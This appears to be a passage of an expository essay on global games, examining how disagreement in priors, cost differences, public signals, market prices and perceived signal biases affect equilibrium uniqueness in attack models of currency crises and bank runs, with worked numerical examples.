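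More dispersed priors raise D, but noisier private signals lower it, even though they too make agents' information more varied. The errors in private signals contribute √α_x/α_p to D, so doubling their standard deviation, which cuts the precision α_x to a quarter, halves their contribution. An agent who knows that her signal is noisier gives it less weight, and the weight falls faster than the errors grow. But an agent who learns that others disagree with her doesn't trust her own prior any less, because in this model she doesn't treat their priors as evidence. Doubling σ_μ therefore doubles its contribution to D.

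For the same reason, the spread of opinion is a poor guide to the number of equilibria. The standard deviation of agents' estimates, for a given θ, equals D times the weight that agents put on their priors, α_p/(α_x + α_p). Suppose α_p is 4 and everyone has the same prior. The standard deviation is then 0.2 whether signals have a precision of 1 or 16. But D is 0.25 at the lower precision, where there can be three equilibria, and 1 at the higher, where there is always one. To count the equilibria from a survey of forecasts, an economist would also have to know how much of each forecast comes from the forecaster's prior.

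### How disagreement moves a unique threshold

Where there is only one equilibrium, disagreement still moves its threshold θ*, always towards 1/2. If θ* is above 1/2, more than half of the agents attack when the state is at the threshold, so the typical tipping point is below θ*. Disagreement spreads the tipping points out, which moves more agents above θ* than below it, so the attack shrinks and the threshold falls. If θ* is below 1/2, the threshold rises.

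With α_x = α_p = 4 and c = 1/2, the threshold is 0.77 when all agents have a prior mean of 0.4. It falls to 0.65 when prior means average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4. When the average is 0.6, the same amount of disagreement raises the threshold from 0.23 to 0.35. Disagreement thus protects a status quo that most people think is weak and endangers one that most people think is strong, because some agents then depart from the majority view.

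Disagreement also makes the outcome less sensitive to average opinion. In the same example, when the average prior mean is near 0.5, the threshold moves about four times as far as that average if all agents have the same prior, and about 1.7 times as far if σ_μ is 0.4. As σ_μ grows, θ* approaches 1/2 regardless of the cost of attacking, because half the population becomes convinced that the status quo will fall and the other half that it will survive, however many people attack.

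### Differences in cost give the same equation

We can get the same equation from a population that doesn't disagree, so the stability need not come from disagreement. Suppose that agents share a prior with mean μ but differ in what an attack costs them. For example, one speculator may borrow more cheaply than another, or one protester may have more to lose from an arrest. Agent i knows her own cost c_i, and everyone knows the distribution of costs across the population. Let Φ⁻¹(c_i) follow a normal distribution with mean Φ⁻¹(c) and standard deviation σ_c, so that every cost is between 0 and 1 and the median is c.

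Agent i's tipping point becomes

w_i = μ + (√α_x/α_p) ε_i + √(α_x + α_p) · Φ⁻¹(c_i)/α_p.

The third term now varies across agents instead of the first. The mean is the same as before, with μ in place of E[μ], and the standard deviation is

D = √(α_x/α_p² + (α_x + α_p)σ_c²/α_p²).

So the equation for θ* is the same, with √(α_x + α_p)·σ_c/α_p in place of σ_μ. In the running example, disagreement of 0.311 has the same effect as costs with σ_c = 0.556, which puts about two-thirds of the agents' costs between 0.29 and 0.71. The population with different priors and the one with different costs also produce attacks of the same size at every value of θ, not only at the threshold. With the precisions fixed, data on attacks and their outcomes therefore cannot distinguish the two populations.

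Kuhle's contrast between differing priors and differing signals still stands, but this equivalence narrows what it means. Uniqueness comes from any difference between agents that they act on in full, without discounting it as possible error, rather than from disagreement itself. Differences in agents' priors and costs are of this kind, but differences caused by errors in their signals are not.

### How to tell disagreement from differences in cost

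Distinguishing differences in priors from differences in costs would require data on beliefs or on changes in what agents know. If all agents face the same cost c, everyone who attacks thinks the chance of success is above c, and everyone who stays out thinks it is below c. If costs differ, the two groups' beliefs can overlap. An agent with a cost of 0.3 attacks when she puts the chance of success at 0.4, while one with a cost of 0.7 stays out even at 0.6. A survey that asked participants to estimate the chance of success, and then recorded who attacked, could separate the two explanations.

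Another way to tell different priors from different costs is to let agents pool their information. Agents who share a prior and differ only in cost will agree about θ once they have seen the same signals, though they may still choose differently. Agents with different priors will still disagree about θ, as Ana and Ben did about the train.

The two populations also react differently when agents become more confident in their priors. When α_x = 1 and α_p = 4, D is 0.51 both in a population with different costs and σ_c = 0.8 and in a population with different priors and σ_μ = 0.447, so each has one equilibrium. Raising α_p to 16 halves the standard deviation of each agent's prior. D then falls to 0.45 in the population with different priors, which still has one equilibrium. In the population with different costs, D falls to 0.22 and several equilibria become possible.

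If all agents know that θ is 0.5, then everyone attacking and nobody attacking are both equilibria for any costs between 0 and 1. Differences in cost help produce a unique equilibrium only when agents share some doubt about θ, because only then can the agents with the lowest costs find it worth attacking alone. When agents are nearly certain of different values of θ, some of them are sure that the status quo will fall whatever others do.

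### Earlier results on differences in payoffs

Economists knew before Kuhle that differences between agents can remove multiple equilibria. *Ruling Out Multiplicity and Indeterminacy* (Herrendorf, Valentinyi and Waldmann, 1999) showed this in a model with no private signals and no disagreement. People choose at birth, once and for all, whether to work in agriculture or manufacturing. Agriculture pays everyone the same. Manufacturing pays more when more people work in it, and pays more to those with a talent for it. If everyone has nearly the same talent, the economy can settle with either many or few people in manufacturing, depending on what people expect.

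Herrendorf and colleagues then spread out the distribution of talent while keeping one steady state of the economy fixed. With little variation, there are several steady states, and many paths can start from the chosen one. With an intermediate amount, there are still several steady states, and more than one path may start from a point near the chosen one, but no path there has others arbitrarily close to it. With enough variation, there is one steady state and one equilibrium path from any starting point. Their explanation is that, even if beliefs change, too few people will find it worth changing sector to make the new beliefs come true.

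For the chosen steady state to be stable, the extra return to manufacturing from one more worker, multiplied by the number of workers that this extra return attracts, must be less than 1. Spreading out talent lowers the second factor, because fewer workers are close to indifferent between the two sectors. The condition in the attack game has the same form, but there the product is the slope of the S-shaped curve, which disagreement lowers in the same way.

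Ui (2001), in *Correlated Quantal Responses and Equilibrium Selection*, connected this kind of result to global games. He started from a puzzle. In McKelvey and Palfrey's model of quantal response equilibrium, where a random term affects each player's payoff from each action, the equilibrium is unique when the random terms are large. In a global game, it is unique when the noise is small. Ui put both in one model with two players and two actions. In one of his examples, the players get 2 each if both choose the first action, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. A normal random term with variance v is then added to the payoff of each action, and the two players' terms for the same action have correlation r. Each player sees only her own payoffs. The equilibrium is unique if

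v > 0.716 · (1 − r)/(1 + r).

If the players' terms are unrelated, the variance must be above 0.716. At a correlation of 0.5 it need only be above 0.24, and at 0.9 above 0.04. Either a large variance or a high correlation can therefore guarantee uniqueness. When the variance is large, a player thinks the other's payoffs are about equally likely to be strong enough to settle the choice in either direction. When the correlation is high, she expects the other's payoffs to be close to her own and is unsure whose are higher. Either way, she puts the chance that the other chooses the first action at about one half, the belief that is central to the standard global game. Kuhle's D includes both effects, since the term √α_x/α_p comes from private signals, as in a global game, and σ_μ comes from lasting differences between agents.

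Ui also considers the case where the random terms are common to both players and each sees them with her own error, as in Carlsson and van Damme's model. The required variance becomes 0.716·(1 − r)/(r²(1 + r)). At a correlation of 0.9 this is 0.05, close to the earlier figure of 0.04. At a correlation of 0.1 it is about 59 instead of 0.59, and it grows without limit as r falls to zero. The factor r² appears because players discount their signals. A player who sees her own payoff gives it full weight, whereas a player with a noisy signal of a shared payoff gives the signal a weight of only r. Discounting is also why priors and signal errors have opposite effects in Kuhle's model.

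Morris and Shin (2004), in *Heterogeneity and Uniqueness in Interaction Games*, extended the unified treatment from games of incomplete information to games in which players interact only with their neighbours and games in which players are matched at random. In all three, heterogeneity can produce a unique equilibrium when actions are complements. Mason and Valentinyi (2003), in *Independence and Heterogeneity in Games of Incomplete Information*, gave a sufficient condition for a unique equilibrium in which each player's action moves in one direction with her private information. Kuhle added an exact condition for uniqueness in a large population with differing priors, which holds for any precision of the signals and not only when they are nearly exact.

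### What the result depends on

In the attack game, as in the model of Herrendorf and colleagues, each agent chooses between two actions. *On Payoff Heterogeneity in Games with Strategic Complementarities* argues that the earlier results on heterogeneity are relevant mainly to such binary choices. Suppose instead that players can choose any number, and that each player's best choice is a personal constant plus half the average choice of the others. If the average rises by 1, everyone's best choice rises by 1/2, however much the personal constants vary. Nobody is committed to one action, so heterogeneity does not reduce the number of players who respond to others. If choices have an upper and a lower limit, heterogeneity again tends to weaken the feedback, because more players are stuck at one of the limits. It is therefore unclear how far Kuhle's result would apply to speculators who choose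 how much currency to sell and face no tight limits on the amount.

Differences between agents can also undermine uniqueness when agents trade with each other. In Campos (2013), *Risk-sharing and crises*, agents with different risk aversion can insure one another before deciding whether to attack. These trades shift wealth between agents depending on the state of the economy, which changes whose decision matters most for a crisis. If attacking is relatively safe, expectations about the attack affect the trades, which in turn affect the attack, so several equilibria may exist even with arbitrarily small noise in the signals.

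Agents in Kuhle's model can't watch each other, so they also have to infer the size of the attack from their beliefs about θ and their knowledge of others' priors. In a bank run, though, depositors can see the queue. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2021), in *Observing Actions in Global Games*, study the attack game with a flat prior, where each agent gets a private signal of the attack's net size, A − θ, before final decisions. They look for steady states, in which nobody who has seen the queue wants to join or leave it. If the precision of these signals is above 2π (a standard deviation below 0.399), agents can coordinate on several equilibria, because other depositors see each person who joins the queue and more of them join as a result.

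Observing others doesn't always bring back multiple equilibria. In Kuhle's (2026) *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, two players each prepare an action, get a noisy look at the other's preparations, and then either go ahead or start again at a cost. If these looks are accurate and the cost is small, small random mistakes are enough to make both players choose the better outcome with probability close to 1, even when the safe outcome is risk-dominant. Neither of these models includes differing priors, so they don't show how disagreement would affect agents who can see each other prepare.

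The figure 0.399 depends on the normal distribution. For any continuous distribution of tipping points, the equilibrium is unique for every average prior if and only if the density never exceeds 1, which is the earlier condition that no interval of length 0.01 contains more than 1% of agents. A normal distribution meets this condition if its standard deviation is large enough, but a population divided into two camps may fail it however large the standard deviation, if agents within each camp agree closely. Suppose that half of the agents have a prior mean of 0.25 and the other half 1.75, with α_x = 1, α_p = 10 and c = 1/2. The standard deviation of the prior means is 0.75, almost twice the 0.399 that would suffice under a normal distribution, yet there are three equilibria, with thresholds of about 0.003, 0.25 and 0.497. The half with the higher prior mean never attacks, but members of the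 other half agree closely enough to coordinate either on a large attack or on almost none.

The assumption that everyone is equally confident matters less. If agent i has her own prior precision α_i, it replaces α_p in her tipping point, and the condition on the density stays the same. But the tipping points no longer follow a normal distribution, so D alone doesn't determine whether the condition holds. A group of unusually confident moderates could raise the density in the middle above 1 even when the whole population disagrees widely.

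The hardest assumption to satisfy in practice may be that the distribution of priors is common knowledge. The equilibrium stays unique because agents know that they disagree. Suppose that in the running example with σ_μ = 0.4, where the equilibrium is unique, each agent wrongly believed that everyone else shared her own prior mean. She would then calculate D as 0.25, as under a common prior. The 18% of agents whose prior means are between 0.41 and 0.59 would each find three possible thresholds and have no way to choose between them. Knowing about the disagreement would not help if agents took it as evidence, because each would then move her estimate towards the average prior, which would act as shared information.

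## Does disagreement still secure one equilibrium when there are public signals?

Speculators read the same official statistics, watch the same prices and hear how heavily others are selling. Kuhle adds three public signals to the attack game, one at a time: a noisy report on θ, the price of an asset, and a noisy measure of the attack itself. He concludes that differing priors, unlike differing private signals, are a "robust anchor" for a unique equilibrium. This is correct if disagreement can be as large as we like, but for any fixed amount of disagreement, a precise enough public signal makes several equilibria possible again.

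### A public report of fixed quality

Suppose every agent sees a report Z = θ + noise, where the noise is normal with precision α_z. All agents know that the others see it, and they agree on how precise it is. Agent i's estimate of θ is now

(α_x x_i + α_p μ_i + α_z Z)/α, where α = α_x + α_p + α_z.

As before, an agent attacks if her estimate is below θ* − Φ⁻¹(c)/√α. Setting the true state to θ* and collecting the terms in θ* gives her tipping point:

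w_i = (α_p μ_i + α_z Z + √α_x ε_i + √α · Φ⁻¹(c))/(α_p + α_z).

Z moves everyone's tipping point by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the differences between agents. Those come only from μ_i and ε_i, and the standard deviation of tipping points is

√V/(α_p + α_z), where V = α_x + α_p²σ_μ².

By the same argument as without a public signal, the equilibrium is unique for all values of Z, the average prior and the cost if and only if this spread is at least 0.399. Kuhle states only the "if" half, but the "only if" half follows as before, with Z in place of the average prior.

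Since α_z appears only in the denominator, a more precise report always makes uniqueness harder to obtain. For example, with α_x = 1, α_p = 4 and σ_μ = 0.35, the spread without a report is 0.43 and there is one equilibrium. A report with α_z above about 0.31 makes several equilibria possible. Such a report can have a standard deviation of 1.8, much less accurate than any agent's private signal.

Whether a particular case has several equilibria depends on the value of the report. The table assumes an average prior of 1/2 and a cost of 1/2. The last column gives the level of disagreement that would guarantee one equilibrium for every possible report.

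| Precision of the report, α_z | Spread of tipping points | Reports Z that give several equilibria | Chance of such a report if θ = 0.5 | σ_μ needed for uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | none | 0% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 8% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 39% | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.11 to 0.89 | 88% | 1.98 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.03 to 0.97 | over 99% | 10.4 |

With α_z = 1 and a report of exactly 0.5, for example, the possible thresholds are about 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83.

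The report reduces the weight that agents put on their priors, though it doesn't change anyone's prior mean. In this example, the standard deviation of agents' estimates for a given θ is 0.34 without the report and 0.016 after a report with a precision of 100. Agents who started far apart then hold almost the same view and can predict each other's choices.

### When greater confidence in the prior helps

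In the game without public signals, greater confidence in the prior always worked against uniqueness. With a report, it can help. Kuhle shows that raising α_p increases the spread of tipping points if

σ_μ² > α_x/(α_p α_z),

and reduces it if the inequality is reversed. A more confident agent gives less weight to her private signal, which brings agents closer together. But she also gives less weight to the report, which all agents share, so her own prior matters more. The second effect wins when agents disagree widely, the report is precise and private signals are poor.

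For example, let α_x = 1, α_z = 2 and σ_μ = 0.6. There is always one equilibrium if α_p is below 0.75 or above 2.42, and several are possible in between. As α_p grows without limit, the spread approaches σ_μ, so a population that disagrees by more than 0.399 and is stubborn enough will have one equilibrium despite the report.

More precise private signals also help secure a single equilibrium. If α_x grows while α_z stays fixed, the spread grows without limit, as Metz and Hellwig found for a common prior. This result requires that the precision of public information not depend on what individuals know, which is unlikely if the public information is a market price.

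### A price that pools private information

Atkeson raised this problem in his comment on Morris and Shin's bank-run paper. Market prices coordinate actions by making supply equal demand, and asset prices also bring beliefs together by pooling what many people know. He thought it was unclear how Morris and Shin's argument would carry over to a model with markets, because it needs agents to hold different beliefs in equilibrium, and agents who all see the same asset prices typically don't.

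*Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) models an asset price as a public signal. Agents start with a flat prior on θ and receive private signals. They then trade an asset that pays θ, see its price, and decide whether to attack. The asset's supply is random, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_s, and nobody observes it, so the price reveals θ only imperfectly. A price that revealed θ exactly would restore common knowledge.

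Each trader buys an amount equal to her expected gain per unit, divided by the variance of the payoff times her risk aversion, γ. At price p, this comes to (α_x/γ)(x_i − p). The private errors cancel across the population, so total demand is (α_x/γ)(θ − p). Setting this equal to the random supply gives

p = θ − (γ/α_x) · supply.

The price is therefore a public signal of θ with precision

α_z = α_x²/(γσ_s)².

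Doubling the precision of private signals makes every trader respond twice as strongly to the gap between her signal and the price. A supply shock of a given size then moves the price half as far from θ, so the price's precision quadruples.

For a flat prior, uniqueness requires √α_x/α_z to be at least 0.399. Raising α_x increases this ratio when the precision of the public signal is fixed, but reduces it when the public signal is the market price, because α_z then grows with the square of α_x. If γσ_s is 1, there is one equilibrium at every price only if α_x is at most about 1.85. If private signals instead have a standard deviation of 0.1, so that α_x is 100, the price has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the ratio is 0.001. Angeletos and Werning prove that as either the private noise or the supply noise vanishes, there is one equilibrium in which the status quo survives at every θ between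 0 and 1, and another in which it falls at every such θ.

Better information can also make outcomes more erratic when there is still only one equilibrium. With c = 1/2, the status quo falls if θ is below

Φ(ε/(γσ_sσ_x)),

where σ_x is the standard deviation of the private signals and ε is the supply shock in standard deviations. Let γσ_s be 1 again. An unusually large supply, with ε = 1, lowers the price and makes the status quo look weak. The threshold then rises from 0.5 to 0.69 if σ_x is 2, and to 0.84 if σ_x is 1. The more precise private information makes the outcome depend more on a shock unrelated to θ.

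In another version of the model, the asset pays less when the attack is larger, as a country's shares might in a currency crisis. A higher price discourages attackers, which raises the asset's payoff, so demand can increase as the price rises. The same supply can then match demand at three different prices, even though agents have only one equilibrium strategy once they know the price.

### How general is the market result?

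Multiple equilibria return if public precision grows faster than the square root of private precision, α_x. This condition is easy to satisfy. In an example from Angeletos and Werning, N randomly chosen people announce their private signals on a talk show. The resulting public signal has precision N·α_x, which grows in proportion to α_x and so meets the condition.

However, noise in the asset's payoff can slow the growth in the price's precision. Suppose the asset pays θ plus a random amount unrelated to the status quo, as most shares do. Traders then face a risk that better information about θ cannot remove, which limits how aggressively they trade as their signals improve. The price's precision therefore has an upper limit, and the equilibrium is unique once private signals are precise enough. If γσ_s is 1 and the extra payoff has a standard deviation of 0.2, several equilibria are possible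 only when σ_x is between about 0.004 and 0.63. If the extra standard deviation is 0.5, there is one equilibrium for every σ_x. But if the asset's payoff depends on the attack, this extra noise does not prevent several equilibria when private signals become exact.

Tsyvinski, Mukherji and Hellwig (2006) conclude more broadly, in *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises*, that the uniqueness results of global games don't apply to market-based models of currency crises. In their model, traders have different information and the market sets the interest rate, which affects both who holds domestic assets and whether the currency is devalued. These two roles produce several equilibria, which private noise doesn't remove except in special cases. The version with extra payoff noise suggests that their conclusion is too strong for markets in general, because uniqueness depends on how much prices can reveal.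 Nikola Tarashev (2003) also studied currency crises with market interest rates and looked for conditions that give one equilibrium.

In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) listed the market result among the recent criticisms of their approach, along with Christopher Sims's objection that debates about relative precision have no conceptual basis unless we know what the noisy signals are in real life. They responded by looking for conditions on agents' beliefs about each other, stated without reference to signals, that guarantee a unique outcome.

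### Disagreement in the market

Kuhle gives the traders different priors. Optimists now buy more than pessimists, but everyone knows the average prior and can allow for its effect on the price. Individual departures from the average cancel out, as private errors do, so the price's precision is still α_x²/(γσ_s)². Substituting this for α_z in the earlier condition gives one equilibrium at every price if

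√V/(α_p + α_x²/(γσ_s)²) ≥ 0.399.

For any α_x, this condition holds if there is enough disagreement. But better private signals now make uniqueness harder to secure, the opposite of their earlier effect, because they improve the price so quickly that the shared information outweighs the differences in priors. With α_p = 4, γσ_s = 1 and σ_μ = 0.5, the equilibrium is unique as long as α_x is below about 1.34. At α_x = 4, uniqueness requires σ_μ to be at least 1.93. At α_x = 100 (a private standard deviation of 0.1), it requires σ_μ to be at least about 1,000.

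If private signals are almost uninformative, the price is too, and uniqueness again depends on whether σ_μ reaches 0.399. In Angeletos and Werning's version, very noisy private signals always give a unique equilibrium, because the prior is flat and agents have no shared information to coordinate on besides the price.

### Seeing the attack itself

In the third case, all agents see a noisy public measure of the attack,

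S = Φ⁻¹(A) + noise,

where the noise is normal with standard deviation σ_ε. The transformation Φ⁻¹ keeps all beliefs normal. Taken literally, agents respond to actions that others are choosing at the same moment. Angeletos and Werning, whose specification Kuhle uses, treat this as shorthand for people revising their plans as they watch each other. They report similar results for a version in which some agents move first and the others see a noisy measure of what the first group did.

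A large attack suggests a weak status quo, so S also carries information about θ. When agents use a given cutoff, raising θ by one unit lowers Φ⁻¹(A) by α_x/√V. S is therefore worth as much as a direct public signal of θ with precision

α_z = α_x²/(σ_ε²V).

Disagreement increases V and so lowers α_z. When priors vary widely, the size of the attack depends less on θ, so observing the attack reveals less about θ.

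Several equilibria can now arise in two ways. First, after agents see a particular value of S, more than one threshold θ* might be consistent with it. Kuhle shows that there is only one threshold for every S if

(√V + α_x/(σ_ε²√V))/α_p ≥ 0.399.

The second term in the brackets comes from the public signal, so the signal makes uniqueness easier to achieve. If agents come to expect a higher threshold, they become more willing to attack. But they must then infer that an attack of the observed size came from a stronger status quo than they had thought, which makes attacking less attractive. This correction is stronger when the signal is more precise.

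Disagreement raises the first term and lowers the second, so increasing it can first eliminate uniqueness and then restore it. The sum is smallest when √V equals √α_x/σ_ε. With α_x = 1, α_p = 12 and σ_ε = 0.5, there is one threshold for every S if everyone has the same prior, but some values of S allow several thresholds when σ_μ is between 0.034 and about 0.30.

Second, the same θ and the same noise might be consistent with more than one value of S. Agents who see a large attack join it, which makes the large attack real, and agents who see a small one stay out. To rule this out, Kuhle asks when the state that agents infer from S always falls as S rises. Differentiating gives the condition

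√V/(α_p + α_z) ≥ 0.399,

with the α_z of this case. It is the same inequality as for a public report. The working-paper version of his Proposition 5 prints a weaker condition, in which σ_μ² is divided by 1 + α_z/α_p instead of by its square. The derivative in the paper's own proof leads to the squared version. The difference matters when, for example, α_x = α_p = 4, σ_μ = 0.5 and σ_ε² = 0.5. Then α_z is 4, and the left-hand side is 0.43 as printed but 0.35 when corrected, so the printed condition guarantees one equilibrium where several are possible. The paper's conclusions about extreme cases don't change.

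The second condition implies the first, so it alone determines whether the equilibrium as a whole is unique. It always becomes easier to satisfy as disagreement grows, because √V rises and α_z falls. Kuhle's warning that more disagreement may not help at intermediate levels is therefore correct only for the number of thresholds at a given S. In the example with α_p = 12, some states are already consistent with several values of S under a common prior, and the equilibrium becomes unique overall only when σ_μ reaches about 0.396.

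A very precise signal of the attack leaves one threshold for each value of S but allows several values of S for some states. With a flat prior, Angeletos and Werning find that the threshold for a given S is always unique, but that several outcomes are possible if σ_ε²σ_x is below 0.399. Several outcomes can also arise when agents observe the attack privately, as in Grafenhofer and Kuhle's model of the bank queue. Grafenhofer and Kuhle also give each agent separate private signals of θ and of the size of the attack, and find a continuum of equilibria if the errors about the attack never exceed a fixed limit below 0.5. They suggest non-binding test votes in a parliament and letters of intent from investors as real examples of people observing each other before committing.

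### How strong is the anchor?

Kuhle describes prior dispersion as the only parameter that can ensure uniqueness whatever the values of the others. For a public signal of θ with precision α_z, the disagreement that guarantees uniqueness is

σ_μ ≥ √((α_p + α_z)²/(2π) − α_x)/α_p

whenever the expression under the root is positive. If it is negative, private signals are sufficient on their own. As long as α_p is above zero, some finite σ_μ always satisfies the condition, which is the sense in which Kuhle is right. But the required amount grows without limit as the public signal improves. Once there is a public signal, no single figure is enough for every precision, as 0.399 was without one.

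Whether the equilibrium is unique therefore depends on which quantity goes to its limit first. If we hold the public precision fixed and increase disagreement without limit, there is one equilibrium. If we hold disagreement fixed and make the public signal exact, several equilibria are possible. If disagreement and public precision both grow while α_p and α_x stay fixed, the equilibrium remains unique only if σ_μ stays above about 0.4 times α_z/α_p. Kuhle's Corollary 3, which covers the game with a signal of the attack, takes only the first of these limits.

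The first limit is also less realistic when public information is precise. In the table above, a report with a precision of 100 requires σ_μ to be 10.4. Only about 4% of agents would then have a prior mean between 0 and 1, the range in which the size of the attack matters. Nearly everyone else would start out either almost certain that the status quo was doomed or almost certain that it was invulnerable. It is hard to think of a bank or currency peg that depositors or speculators disagree about that much.

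Still, more disagreement never turns a unique equilibrium into multiple equilibria in any of the three cases. By contrast, more precise private signals favor uniqueness when the public signal has a fixed quality but can undermine it when the public signal is a price.

All three cases assume that agents disagree about θ but agree on how to read the public signal. Suppose instead that each agent believes the report overstates θ by her own amount b_i. These amounts are independent of the priors and normally distributed with standard deviation σ_b, and everyone knows their distribution. Agent i then treats Z − b_i as the unbiased signal, and the spread of tipping points becomes

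√(V + α_z²σ_b²)/(α_p + α_z).

As the report becomes exact, the spread approaches σ_b instead of zero. In the example with α_z = 100 and σ_μ = 0.35, a σ_b of 0.45 gives a spread of 0.43, which is enough to ensure a single equilibrium. So if depositors disagree enough about whether a bank's published accounts are honest, publishing more precise accounts won't bring back multiple equilibria.

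## Can disagreement move the threshold even when signals are almost exact?

The answer depends on what agents disagree about. In Kuhle's model they disagree about θ, and this disagreement stops mattering as private signals become exact, because agents then give almost no weight to their priors. *Sentiments and rationalizability* (Mathevet 2010) illustrates the same decline in the prior's influence in a two-player game.

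Agents can also disagree about how their signals compare with each other's. The marginal agent may know θ almost perfectly, but she still has to guess how many others have signals above the cutoff. That depends on how her error ranks among theirs, and halving every error leaves the ranking unchanged. So if each agent thinks the others tend to receive higher signals than she does, more precise signals don't remove the disagreement.

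### Two players who each expect the other to be more optimistic

Izmalkov and Yildiz (2008), in *Investor Sentiments*, start from Carlsson and van Damme's investment game, in which investing pays θ, less 1 if the other player stays out. Here θ is the value of the project, so players invest when their signals are high. Player i sees

x_i = θ + εη_i,

where η_i is an error between −1 and 1 and ε sets the size of the noise. Every value of θ in a wide interval is equally likely beforehand, and the players agree on that. They may disagree about the errors. Each has her own beliefs about the pair (η_1, η_2), and these beliefs are common knowledge. Each also thinks that her own signal is unbiased, which costs no generality, because a player who thought it biased would correct for that.

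Sentiment, q, is the probability a player gives to the other having the higher signal:

q = Pr_i(η_j > η_i).

With a common prior, the two players use the same probabilities, so if Ana gives Ben an 80% chance of having the higher signal, Ben must give Ana 20%. If their positions are also symmetric, the two numbers must be equal, so both are 50%. Without a common prior, Ana and Ben can each give the other 80%, even though they can't both be right and each knows that the other disagrees.

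For example, let q = 0.8 and suppose Ana believes her own signal is practically exact, and Ben's is 0.01 too high with probability 0.8 and 0.04 too low with probability 0.2. Ben believes the same with the roles reversed. A player with signal x expects to earn x minus the probability that the other stays out if she invests. She stays out if x is below 0 and invests if x is above 1, whatever she expects the other to do.

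We can delete dominated strategies starting from the highest signals. If Ana's signal is between 0.99 and 1, she thinks Ben's signal is above 1 with probability 0.8, so the chance that he stays out is at most 0.2. Her expected payoff from investing is at least 0.79, so she invests. Ben can work this out, and the same reasoning applies to him, so both invest at any signal above 0.99, then at any signal above 0.98, and so on. The boundary stops at 0.2, where a 20% chance of investing alone reduces the expected payoff from investing to zero.

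The elimination can also start from the bottom. If Ana's signal is between 0 and 0.04, she thinks that Ben's is below 0 with probability 0.2. Investing then earns her at most x − 0.2, which is negative, so she stays out. Each further round raises the boundary by 0.04, and after five rounds it also reaches 0.2. If all the errors were ten times smaller, the boundaries would move a tenth as far in each round, but they would still meet at 0.2.

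In general, both boundaries converge to the point at which the marginal player is indifferent, where x̂ − (1 − q) = 0. The cutoff is therefore

x̂ = 1 − q.

A player invests when x + q is above 1, so raising q by 0.1 encourages investment as much as raising the value of the project by 0.1. If q is 0.5, the cutoff is 0.5, as under a common prior. If q is 0.8, the cutoff is 0.2, and the players miss out on a worthwhile project only when θ is between 0 and 0.2.

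Izmalkov and Yildiz stress that the deletion argument doesn't rely on equilibrium, which has weak foundations without a common prior. If players can hold different beliefs about the errors, it is not obvious why they should hold the same beliefs about each other's behaviour.

### Why unbiased signals leave q free

In the example, Ana thinks that Ben's signal is right on average, because 0.8 × 0.01 equals 0.2 × 0.04. She expects his estimate of θ to equal hers, expects him to expect the same of hers, and so on. The same construction gives any q between 0 and 1 if each player thinks that the other's error is (1 − q)s with probability q and −qs with probability 1 − q, for some small s. The average error is zero for every q. When q is near 1, each player thinks that the other's signal is nearly always slightly too high and very occasionally too low by much more.

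The average doesn't matter because Ana only needs to know whether Ben's signal is above the cutoff, not how far above. This depends on the payoffs. If each player instead chooses a number, and her best choice is a linear function of the number she expects the other to choose, the relevant quantity is the expected difference between the two errors, E_i(η_j − η_i). As long as the equilibrium is stable, the effect of that difference disappears as the noise goes to zero.

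The two players need not have the same q. Suppose Ben agrees with Ana that he has an 80% chance of the higher signal, so that one distribution could describe both their beliefs. His cutoff is then slightly higher than hers, by just enough that each player, on receiving a signal equal to their own cutoff, thinks the other equally likely to invest or stay out. As the noise vanishes, both cutoffs tend to 0.5. If Ben instead gives Ana a 50% chance, their beliefs conflict. If both players think the difference between their signals is normally distributed, with the same spread, the formula that Izmalkov and Yildiz give for this case yields an effective q of about 0.66 and a cutoff of 0.34. Ana's belief that Ben probably has the higher signal therefore moves the limiting cutoff only to the extent that Ben doesn't share it.

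### A large attack

Izmalkov and Yildiz also study attacks by a continuum of agents. In their version, θ measures the weakness of the status quo, the reverse of its meaning in the attack game, so agents attack when their signals are high. An attack succeeds if the share of attackers reaches r(θ), which falls as θ rises. Attacking costs c and brings u(θ) if the attack succeeds.

Each agent believes that her own error has the distribution function F and that everyone else's has the distribution function G. The counterpart of q is now a function:

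q(p) = F(G⁻¹(p)).

q(p) is the probability an agent assigns to at least a share 1 − p of the others having higher signals than hers. With a common prior, F and G are the same, so q(p) = p, which is the uniform belief of the marginal agent in the standard theory.

To find the cutoff, consider an agent whose signal is exactly x̂. The others attack if their signals are above x̂, so the attackers are the people with higher signals than hers. If her error is η_i, their share is 1 − G(η_i). When signals are almost exact, she knows that the attack needs a share of about r(x̂). It succeeds if η_i is at most G⁻¹(1 − r(x̂)), which to her has probability q(1 − r(x̂)). She is indifferent if

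q(1 − r(x̂)) · u(x̂) = c.

When q(p) = p, this becomes the corrected condition for Morris and Shin's currency attack. Izmalkov and Yildiz prove that as the noise vanishes, each agent has a single rationalizable action at every signal other than x̂. They also prove that if q(p) rises at every p, the cutoff falls and the status quo is more likely to collapse.

The attack game corresponds to u = 1 and r(θ) = 1 − θ. Let c be 1/2, and suppose each agent thinks that everyone else's signal is too high by one standard deviation of the noise. Izmalkov and Yildiz confine the errors to a bounded range, but a normal distribution is a good enough approximation here. Then q(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 1), and the condition q(x̂) = 1/2 gives x̂ = Φ(−1), or about 0.16, compared with 0.5 under a common prior. If we measure strength instead of weakness, the status quo falls whenever its strength is below 0.84, rather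 than only below 0.5.

What matters is the ratio of the perceived bias to the noise. If signals have a standard deviation of 0.01, a perceived bias of 0.01 is enough to produce this shift. To see how this compares with disagreement about θ, return to the attack game with normal signals, where θ is strength and agents attack at low signals. Suppose all agents have the same normal prior, but each thinks that the others' signals understate θ by b. The threshold that agents expect then solves

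θ* = Φ( (α_p/√α_x)(θ* − μ) − √((α_x + α_p)/α_x) · Φ⁻¹(c) + b√α_x ).

Higher signal precision shrinks the first term, which contains the prior, and enlarges the last, which contains the perceived bias. The table uses α_p = 4 and c = 1/2. Without disagreement and with a prior mean of 0.5, the threshold would be 0.5 in every row.

| Standard deviation of signals | θ* if prior means average 0.4 and have a standard deviation of 0.4 | θ* if all prior means are 0.5 but each agent thinks others' signals understate θ by 0.01 |
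|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
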